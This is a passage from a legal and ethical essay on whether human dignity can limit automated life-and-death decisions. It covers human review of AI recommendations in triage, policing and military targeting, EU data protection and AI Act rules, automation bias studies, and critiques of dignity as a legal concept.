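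Better predictions would shorten the list without solving the legal problem. Even if the program were always right, the people on the list would not yet have attacked anyone. Unlike a hijacker, who can save his own life by turning the plane around, a man watching television has no attack to call off. Killing him now because of what he will do next month would mean holding him responsible for a choice he has not made. It would also fail the test of absolute necessity, since the police would have a month to stop him another way.

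Software that detects what someone is doing differs from a profile because it provides evidence of his conduct. A camera that recognises a man aiming a rifle at a crowd provides such evidence, just as a witness would, although the camera may be wrong or the man may be an actor with a prop. That he is young, has debts and lives in a violent district is not evidence of his conduct. This limits what both officers and software may take into account in a decision.

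Predictions are more likely to influence a killing indirectly. For example, officers on their way to a domestic dispute might receive a program's prediction that the man at the address is violent and probably armed. When he reaches into his jacket for his phone, one of them shoots him. Under *McCann*, the officer may have acted lawfully if there were good reasons for the mistaken belief. The state could still have violated the man's right to life because it presented a guess to its officers as fact. To avoid this, the police would have to tell officers how uncertain the prediction is and train them to allow for it being wrong.

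## Is a human's approval enough?

A police officer who shoots a man because a program classified him as dangerous formally makes the decision, but the program largely determines it. Anyone who thinks dignity requires a human decision therefore has to say what makes a decision human. German constitutional law provides no test for this, because its dignity cases do not require a human decision. The nearest legal standards come from data protection and product safety law.

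### What the human has to do

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed at three in the morning, and a program recommends giving it to Patient A over Patient B. The hospital could involve the doctor on duty in several ways:

- **Sign-off:** The program's choice takes effect once the doctor has entered her name.
- **Power to stop:** The doctor can reject the choice or switch the program off, but she need not look at either patient.
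- **Informed decision:** The doctor knows both cases and the program's weaknesses, has time to think, and can depart from the advice without risking her job.

The right standard depends on why a human should be involved. If the purpose is to have someone answer for the death, the doctor who signs needs enough time and information to notice an error, because it would be unfair to blame her for one she could not have noticed. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, the doctor must be able to recognise them, and a second program might do this better. Christof Heyns wanted a human to reckon with each life lost, which requires an informed decision, since a doctor who approves without opening the files has not considered the people in them.

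An informed decision is also the hardest standard to enforce, because a court can easily check whether a doctor signed but not whether she thought about the decision. As a practical substitute, Germany's annulled triage statute required two doctors to examine the patients independently.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company could try to evade Article 22 by paying an employee to approve whatever the software recommends, then claiming that the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing.

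The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

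The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain it properly, because the agency would not be the one deciding and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

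This test is useful against rubber-stamping because it depends on what determines the outcome, not on who signs the decision. If doctors followed a triage program's ranking in almost all cases, a patient could argue that the ranking was the decision. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result in *SCHUFA* depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. Doctors may nearly always follow a ranking because they never check it, or because they check it carefully and find that it is nearly always right. The judges did not have to distinguish between these two explanations.

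Article 22 is also a weak basis for an absolute limit. A statute can authorise fully automated decisions, and the judges justified the rule by risks such as error and discrimination, not by dignity. One of Article 22's main safeguards is the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, which helps a loan applicant but not a patient who dies before anyone reviews the case. Fully automated decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Since an unconscious patient cannot consent, a hospital would in practice need such a law to automate triage completely.

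The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise text among the member states left out the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

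### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act describes the human's role in more detail. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
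- stop the system safely.

This is closer to an informed decision than a mere power to stop the system. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to do what it lists, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum time per case, and a doctor who could do everything on the list might still approve each recommendation without reading it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

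*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on developers, because automation bias also depends on the system's design and the context in which people use it. A developer can warn doctors not to trust a program too much, but cannot hire enough doctors to give them time to check it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also warns against treating oversight as a "panacea".

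None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old program indefinitely without meeting the standard.

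The Act also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), quoted by Verfassungsblog). Europe's most detailed rules on human oversight therefore do not cover software that helps armies choose whom to kill. The official reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. But the weapons talks have so far produced only a disputed phrase about control and human judgement.

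### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report one of the largest experiments on automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a human or an AI and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A draft of the study appeared in 2023, so its participants had far less experience of AI than people have today. The pattern may still hold, but many people would probably fall into a different group now.

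*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested whether a robot's advice could change people's decisions in a simulated missile strike. Participants briefly saw aerial images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians and decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases in the larger version of the experiment. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The participants were not trained soldiers, and no one was in danger. But they had decided before receiving any advice, so asking people to decide first does not reliably protect them from bad advice.

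Doctors can also be misled by incorrect automated advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and diagnostic advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which suggests that the awareness required by Article 14 may not be enough. But the trial does not show that the second group would have done better without the chatbot, because the first group had its help too.

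People may also lose the skills they need to check a program's decisions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume that doctors who can competently overrule a program when it is introduced will still be able to do so years later.

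More accurate programs do not necessarily make review easier. A reviewer who finds an error in every five recommendations stays alert, but a reviewer who finds one in every 500 will probably stop looking, and so catch a smaller share of the errors.

One way to test whether review is genuine is to insert wrong recommendations in a simulation and count how many the reviewers reject. Their rejection rate in actual use is less informative. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers reject 10, they may have caught 10 errors or missed all 50 and overruled 10 correct recommendations.

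### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises claims that officers spent around 20 seconds reviewing each person before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was male. One officer said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

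The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. These rules do not fully answer the allegation, because busy officers may not have followed them. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

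If the officers' account is true, the procedure met the sign-off standard and perhaps gave officers the power to stop, but they did not make informed decisions. Checking whether the target was male could not correct most errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 95 of those 100 are men. The check would save five people and leave 95 in danger. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. At an hour per name, the review would take 1,000 hours. To make careful decisions about thousands of targets, an army would need far more analysts. Otherwise, it would have to accept fewer targets.

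The officers also said that the army had allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant in the early weeks of the war. The army denied this too and said it assessed proportionality separately for each strike. If the officers are right, humans set this limit on civilian deaths, and longer reviews of whether each man was a militant would not have changed it.

In the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Human Rights Watch reports that officials credited AI for much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The organisation argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself as an excuse for skipping the precautions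 that international humanitarian law requires. This argument is persuasive when the army chose to attack quickly, but weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as in air defence.

### Would a careful machine show more respect?

A defender of automation can reply that these examples compare machines with an ideal human. The real alternative may be a frightened soldier or a doctor at the end of a night shift who thinks disabled people's lives are less worth living. A program that considers only the permitted factors and is equally thorough in every case might treat disabled patients with more respect than that doctor would.

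This reply is largely right about what may count. A prejudiced doctor with plenty of time and full authority can still give the bed to the wrong patient because the other has a disability. Researchers can also test a program for such prejudice more thoroughly than they can test a doctor. But a faulty program repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while one doctor's prejudice affects only her own patients.

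The reply does not convince someone who believes that respect includes having another person consider one's case. On this view, even a mediocre doctor provides something that an accurate program does not. But when a doctor approves recommendations without reading them, this belief is a reason to demand more of her or to admit that the program is deciding, not a defense of what she does.

### Can mandatory review cost lives?

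Human review can lead to deaths if reviewers overrule correct advice or take too long. Suppose a program assesses 10,000 emergency calls and misses 200 life-threatening ones. Reviewers catch 60 of these but wrongly downgrade 90 emergencies that the program had recognised. Missed emergencies rise from 200 to 230, not counting any harm from delay.

Some evidence suggests that an AI system can diagnose more accurately alone than when a doctor uses it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, hardly better than the 74 per cent of those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But somebody had already examined the patients and recorded the relevant facts, which is often the hard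 part in an emergency, and the trial did not measure deaths.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested less human review on more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, an AI system assigned most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and also marked suspicious areas. This reduced reading work by 44 per cent. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other, so the reduced review did not lead to more missed cancers. A rule requiring two humans for every scan would have taken more of radiologists' time without a measurable benefit. But at least one radiologist still read each scan, so the trial does not support removing humans altogether.

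Lawmakers can also limit what reviewers may change. If the reviewers of emergency calls could only raise the urgency, they would still catch the 60 missed cases but could not downgrade the other 90, and the number of missed emergencies would fall to 140. False alarms would increase, however, which could delay ambulances for others. An army could let officers remove people from a target list but not add any. Such a rule does not work for the last intensive-care bed, because a doctor who gives it to one patient takes it from another.

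If dignity requires a human decision and nothing can outweigh dignity, the 30 additional missed emergencies cannot justify dropping the review. The state may not shoot down a passenger plane to save people in a stadium, because killing the passengers would violate their dignity. The missed emergencies are comparable only if having a machine assess a call also violates dignity, and no German court has held that it does. Unless a court does so, parliament can treat human review as a safeguard to be judged partly by its results, and its duty to protect life is a reason to change a form of review that leads to more deaths than it prevents.

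## Is dignity too indeterminate to be applied?

A judge could not decide from the word "dignity" alone whether a machine violates it by assessing an emergency call. Critics think the same is true of most disputes about dignity. Some say the word only repeats clearer ideas, which would make it unnecessary but harmless. Others object that judges can make it mean whatever they want, which would be dangerous in a rule that overrides every other interest.

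### Does dignity only mean autonomy?

In *Dignity is a useless concept*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003) argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. In her view, the word seems to mean no more than respect for persons, which requires doctors to obtain informed consent and keep information confidential. A doctor who experiments on patients without asking them has already broken the rule on consent, so saying that the doctor also violated their dignity adds nothing.

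Macklin confined her claim to medical ethics, where she thought people could drop the word "dignity" "without any loss of content". *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate she started, finds that some of her opponents attacked claims she had not made. Still, one can apply her argument to the hijacked plane. Shooting it down kills the passengers without their consent, and respect for persons seems enough to explain why that is wrong.

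Respect for persons does not explain the German rule, because it leaves open whether saving 5,000 spectators could justify killing 100 passengers. The judges used dignity to settle that question. They could not have declared the right to life absolute, because the Basic Law allows statutes to limit that right.

Autonomy is also a poor standard for people who cannot make their own choices. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses court cases about critically ill infants, argues that dignity can extend to people who cannot reason about their own lives. Suppose a hospital passes over a patient with a profound cognitive disability because it thinks her life is worth less. The hospital has not overridden her choice, since she has never been able to make one. Macklin could say that it failed to respect her as a person, but "respect for persons" would then mean much the same as dignity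 and be no more precise.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds the example of voluntary slavery. Someone who sells himself into slavery exercises his autonomy, so anyone who objects needs a reason other than autonomy. The article also points out that "rights", a word Bentham and Marx wanted to do without, could be replaced by the same strategy.

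### Relative, fungible and harmful

In 2008 President George W. Bush's bioethics council published 555 pages of essays on dignity, partly in answer to Macklin. In *The Stupidity of Dignity*, an article in The New Republic, the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the essays and pointed out that they contradicted each other. They said that slavery is wrong because it takes away people's dignity, but also that nothing can take dignity away.

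Pinker thought the concept of dignity had three defects. It is relative, because ideas of what is undignified vary with time and place. It is fungible, because people trade it for other things, as when they accept a colonoscopy for their health. And it can be harmful, because governments and religious leaders have used it to justify repression, such as the fatwa against the novelist Salman Rushdie.

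Most of his examples of the first two defects concern looking dignified, which has little to do with equal worth. A patient having a colonoscopy may feel embarrassed but is worth as much as the doctor, and nobody thinks the hospital has breached Article 1 of the Basic Law. A lawyer can also deal with the contradiction about slavery by saying that slaves keep their worth and that their owners violate their claim to have it respected.

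Autonomy, which Pinker prefers to dignity, has similar problems. Public Discourse, an online journal, replied that people trade away autonomy too, as when they enlist as soldiers. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reported the theologian Paul Griffiths's objection that autonomy is no more straightforward than dignity.

The objection that appeals to dignity can cause harm is harder to dismiss. Pinker warned that third parties can use dignity to condemn what people knowingly choose for themselves, and a French court had already used it that way.

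### The man who wanted to be thrown

In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf tossing" shows. He wore protective gear, and customers at a discotheque threw him a short distance onto an air bed. The mayors of two towns banned the shows, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). Wackenheim challenged both bans and at first won. A court in Marseille found that the shows did not affront human dignity. A court in Versailles held that, even if they did, the mayor could not ban them without particular local circumstances.

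The Conseil d'Etat (1995), France's highest administrative court, reversed both rulings in October 1995. It held that the show violated dignity by its very object, because it used a disabled person as a projectile, even though there were safety measures and Wackenheim took part freely and was paid. The judges treated respect for dignity as part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect. The organiser gave up the shows, and Wackenheim was left without a job.

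He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban affronted his dignity. He said that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The French government also appealed to his dignity, replying that the ban ensured respect for it.

The Committee considered only whether the ban discriminated against Wackenheim, and did not choose between these two ideas of dignity. It found no discrimination, because people with dwarfism were the only people customers could throw. It also accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, "which brings into play considerations of human dignity".

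If dignity meant only autonomy, as Macklin thinks, Wackenheim should have won. But his defeat supports Pinker's warning. Pinker concedes that dwarf tossing might conceivably encourage people to mistreat others with dwarfism, but he would want evidence before banning it. The French ruling did not depend on any. Wackenheim's lawyer predicted that mayors would become censors of public morality. In January 2014 the Conseil d'Etat again relied partly on dignity, this time in an order against a show by the comedian Dieudonné. The textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls that order controversial.

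The case also matters for decisions about life and death because it raises the question of consent. Suppose a passenger on a hijacked plane phones the authorities and asks them to shoot it down. If dignity protects her choices, killing her might not violate it, though killing the other passengers still would. But if dignity is a standard that nobody can waive, killing her would violate it despite her request. The same question would arise if two patients agreed to let a program decide which of them gets the last bed. The 2006 judgment did not decide what effect real consent would have.

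### Judges on both sides

Complaints that dignity is empty are older than modern human rights law. In 1837 the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer called it the shibboleth of "empty-headed moralists". McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, quotes him but relies on more useful evidence, a comparison of court decisions from many countries.

McCrudden found that in cases about abortion, racial hatred, obscenity and social rights, dignity often appears "on both sides of the argument". German judges used dignity in 1975 to protect the foetus. American judges used it in 1992 to support removing restrictions on abortion, in a decision that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that dignity requires a basic level of welfare for unemployed people, and Italy's Constitutional Court derived a right to decent housing from it.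 In Hungary, however, judges used dignity to question social rights that the Communist government had introduced.

He concludes that dignity gives judges more discretion, and that this is one reason they like it. The way the word entered human rights law partly explains this. When the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration, the philosopher Jacques Maritain advised the negotiators to agree on which practices to forbid, such as torture, without trying to agree on why. "Dignity" stood in for a shared theory, and each delegation could supply its own.

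A concept can be useful even when judges disagree about what it means. They also disagree about liberty and equality, and they can agree on a result without sharing a theory. McCrudden considers this defence but thinks the differences between countries are too deep for it, because their courts reach different results as well. Some of that variation may come from different constitutions and histories, so a fairer test is whether the judges of one court, interpreting one text, can apply dignity consistently.

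### Why Canada gave up its dignity test

In *Law v. Canada* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court included human dignity in its guidelines for deciding when a law violates the constitutional right to equality. According to the Library of Parliament (2013), courts often required claimants to compare themselves with a group in similar circumstances and show that their disadvantage impaired their human dignity. Judges assessed the effect on dignity using four factors: whether the claimant's group was already disadvantaged, whether the law relied on stereotypes, whether it aimed to improve the position of a disadvantaged group, and what kind of interest it affected.

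*Gosselin v. Quebec* (2002) shows how flexible the test remained. The majority found no discrimination in a Quebec workfare scheme that gave people under 30 benefits below the poverty line. As McCrudden reports, the Chief Justice reasoned that the scheme promoted young people's self-sufficiency and autonomy, which she regarded as the substance of dignity. One could as easily have argued that having too little to live on is undignified.

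The court abandoned this use of dignity in 2008, in *R v Kapp*, a case about fishing licences for Aboriginal communities. *R v Kapp Taking Section 15 Back to the Future* (2008), a York University comment on the judgment, quotes the main opinion's description of human dignity as "an abstract and subjective notion". The judges admitted that it could be confusing and difficult to apply even with the four factors, and that it had become an additional burden on people claiming equality. They returned to an older test of whether a law draws a distinction on a ground such as race or age, and whether that distinction creates a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping.

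*Kapp* is strong evidence for the critics because the judges who decided it had worked with the *Law* test for nine years. But they did not overrule *Law*, and they kept its four factors as a guide. The comment from York University welcomes the change but finds the new guidance too vague for lower courts. The terms "prejudice" and "stereotyping" also need interpretation.

The Canadian test was also harder to apply than the German one, because courts had to use it to separate acceptable from unacceptable distinctions in ordinary welfare and licensing rules, where few people would think of dignity first. A test for extreme treatment, such as torture, applies to clearer cases.

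In the Women's Court of Canada project, scholars and lawyers rewrite Supreme Court decisions on equality. The academic who rewrote *Law* calls the condemnation of its dignity element "too hasty" in York University's *The Women's Court of Canada* (2009). She had expected it to be easy to give dignity more content, but found that it was not.

### What the defenders can offer

McCrudden does not think dignity is empty. He finds a minimum core that people who use the word appear to share:

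- Every human being has intrinsic worth, simply by being human.
- Other people must respect this worth, which rules out some ways of treating a person.
- The state exists for the sake of individuals, and not the other way round.

This core excludes political doctrines that have had many followers, including racism and the kind of nationalism that treats people as mere parts of a nation. It also casts doubt on the idea that citizens owe the state their lives, which the German judges left open in 2006. But it does not settle whether to shoot down the plane, because passengers and spectators all have intrinsic worth, and a government could claim to serve individuals by saving as many of them as possible. People can agree on the core largely because it does not decide such cases.

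In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave dignity more content by treating it as a high rank that everyone now holds equally. History partly supports him. In Rome, *dignitas* mostly meant the honour due to a person's office or status, and the French Declaration of 1789 opened all public "dignities" to citizens on equal terms. Waldron sees modern law as an attempt to give everyone the respect once reserved for the nobility.

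Lawyers can apply this idea by asking how officials would have to treat someone of high rank. No constable would have slapped a duke for leaning on his desk, so officers may not slap anyone else for it. High rank also suggests a right to a hearing, which might support requiring a person to consider each case before a machine decides it. The idea is less helpful for choosing between people of the same rank. If two dukes need the last intensive-care bed, their rank rules out treating either as inferior but does not determine who should get it.

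Günter Dürig, the scholar behind the object formula, described dignity through its violations instead of defining it. His approach resembles Maritain's advice to the diplomats, and it works well for slavery or torture, which people can recognise without a theory. Hestermeyer, in *Some Thoughts About Human Dignity*, accepts that lists of violations reflect wide agreement but doubts that they can replace a definition. A list does not help with a practice that nobody has yet considered, and this is true of many automated decisions.

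The object formula is supposed to extend the list to new cases. Hestermeyer tests it on two easy ones. Everyone agrees that a police officer who tortures a suspected kidnapper to find a child violates the suspect's dignity, but the officer arguably treats him as a subject, someone who has committed a crime and knows something. Listing government employees' salaries in the budget next to pencils and desks sounds like treating people as objects, yet nobody thinks it violates their dignity. Hestermeyer concludes that the formula at best justifies results that judges have reached by other means.

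Under the Federal Constitutional Court's narrower version of the formula, the budget does not violate dignity, because listing a salary does not deny that an employee has rights. Torture counts as a violation only if we add that the torturer is trying to break the victim's will. That addition is sensible, but it comes from what we already know about torture, not from the word "object".

### Are other legal tests any clearer?

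Another defence is that many legal terms are vague. Judges decide what is "reasonable" or "proportionate", and nobody proposes to abolish those tests. Lawyers can often predict the result because earlier decisions have narrowed the possibilities. The same could happen with dignity, and to some extent it has in Germany, where a lawyer can say with some confidence that a life sentence without hope of release is unconstitutional.

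This is a good answer to anyone who thinks courts cannot apply dignity at all. But proportionality has an advantage, because both sides can tell from its steps what evidence to bring. A government defending a curfew knows it must explain the curfew's purpose and show why milder measures would not work, while someone defending a triage program against the object formula has no comparable list of things to show.

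Vagueness also does more damage in an absolute rule, because judges cannot correct an overly broad definition later. The ban on torture has the same problem, but judges have many decided cases on torture to guide them and hardly any on software.

Hestermeyer worries that lawyers will stretch the concept. The Federal Constitutional Court does not normally review EU law against German basic rights, but it makes an exception for dignity. Anyone who wants the court to intervene therefore has a reason to describe an ordinary complaint as a violation of dignity. In one case, Italy wanted Germany to extradite an American whom an Italian court had sentenced in his absence to 30 years in prison. The Federal Constitutional Court held that judges in Düsseldorf had violated his dignity by approving the extradition without properly examining his claim that he would be unable to defend himself in Italy.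 His complaint was serious, but "fair trial" describes it better than "dignity", so Macklin's criticism applies to constitutional law here as well.

### Turning dignity into criteria for AI

Software developers need to know the rules before they build a system, so they cannot wait for judges to work out the details case by case. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) found in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that the features needed to assess risks to dignity "have not yet been worked out". They suggested some that might matter, including whether a system humiliates or manipulates people, whether the people affected have consented, and whether they can still lead self-determined lives.

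The criterion that a system must not judge people by numbers derived from data about others is hard to limit. Orwat and colleagues share the concern behind it but recognize that computer systems that process personal data always treat people as numbers to some extent, even when an official makes the final decision. If that were enough to violate dignity, much of modern administration would be unconstitutional.

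They therefore emphasise that full automation is special because usually nobody considers any further information about the person. They also argue that algorithms cannot give reasons for their decisions. That argument is weaker now that language models readily produce reasons, though these may not be what determined the output.

Orwat and colleagues want lawmakers to define in advance when automated decisions are forbidden. They suggest a ban could be particularly relevant when the people using a system cannot explain its criteria and their weights to those affected, or when the decision concerns something essential for a decent life.

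These suggestions lead to different results when a hospital allocates its last intensive-care bed. Suppose it can use either a simple score that adds up points for six organs or a neural network that predicts survival more accurately but nobody can explain. A ban on unexplainable decisions would exclude the network and allow the score, even if no doctor looked at the result. A ban on automating essential decisions would exclude both, and probably a computerised lottery too.

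Either ban would be precise enough to apply, but the concept of dignity does not show which one to adopt. Orwat and colleagues call for scientific and political debate about such choices. They worry that the AI Act spreads these choices among many actors, including developers who assess their own systems.

Leonard Kahn proposes a more definite standard for weapons in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. He holds that an attack in a just war meets the basic standard of respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, does not target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them. A court could apply these conditions, but international humanitarian law (IHL) already imposes very similar duties. Kahn also observes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons share, that no other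 weapon has, and that always violates dignity.

The 2025 study by the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee invoked dignity without turning it into specific criteria, while the Geneva draft of December 2025 set out practical limits without mentioning dignity.

### Three rules compared

Even if dignity is too vague to be a general test, it may support narrower rules that are clear enough to apply. The table compares three candidates.

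| Rule | Is it clear when the rule applies? | Has a court or statute applied it? | Does other law already deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill the innocent as a means | Yes, if the state knowingly kills people who did nothing to cause the danger. The words "as a means" and cases of mere risk are unclear. | Yes, in the 2006 aviation security judgment | Partly. The right to life often gives the same result but allows weighing, and IHL permits some civilian deaths. |
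| Do not rank lives by personal features | Mostly. Proxies and features that affect survival are difficult. | Yes, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act and, for disability, in the 2021 triage order | Largely, through discrimination law, but age may not be covered. |
| Do not let a machine decide | No. It depends on how much a human has to do. | Not as a general dignity rule. Data protection law restricts some automated decisions but allows exceptions. | Only in part. IHL and the law on police force require certain assessments but do not clearly reserve them for humans. |

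Hestermeyer argues that the German judges did not need dignity for the ban on killing the innocent. Because the minister would usually have had to act on suspicion, he says, the judges could have struck down the law under the right to life alone, by applying proportionality thoroughly. He is right about uncertain cases, but if a crash is certain, proportionality might favour the 5,000 spectators over the 100 passengers, and only the absolute ban clearly prevents this.

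Dignity therefore makes the most difference in the case where Hestermeyer finds the result shocking. Anyone who shares his reaction will think that dignity is unnecessary when the facts are uncertain and leads to the wrong result when they are certain. A defender of the doctrine will reply that an absolute limit is meant for cases where breaking it looks most justified.

The ban on ranking lives by personal features is the easiest of the three to apply, because testers can check for violations in simulations. The ban rests mostly on discrimination law, as it did in the triage case. But Article 3(3) of the Basic Law does not list age as a forbidden ground. A hospital that preferred all patients under 50 would have to justify this under the general guarantee of equality, which allows distinctions for sufficiently good reasons. Dignity could add a stricter rule here if a court extended the 2006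 judgment's reasoning about people with little time left.

Dignity would add most to the law as a basis for banning machines from making life-and-death decisions, since other law does least to prevent this. That ban is also the rule with the least clear meaning. A judge would first have to settle whether an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has made a decision, and could not do so using any of the definitions of dignity discussed here.

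A legislature could avoid the problem by specifying what the human must do. It might require a named officer to examine the evidence about each target and give that officer the right to refuse. Judges could enforce such a law without first agreeing on what dignity means. Police can already apply the AI Act's ban on some crime predictions without interpreting the word "dignity".
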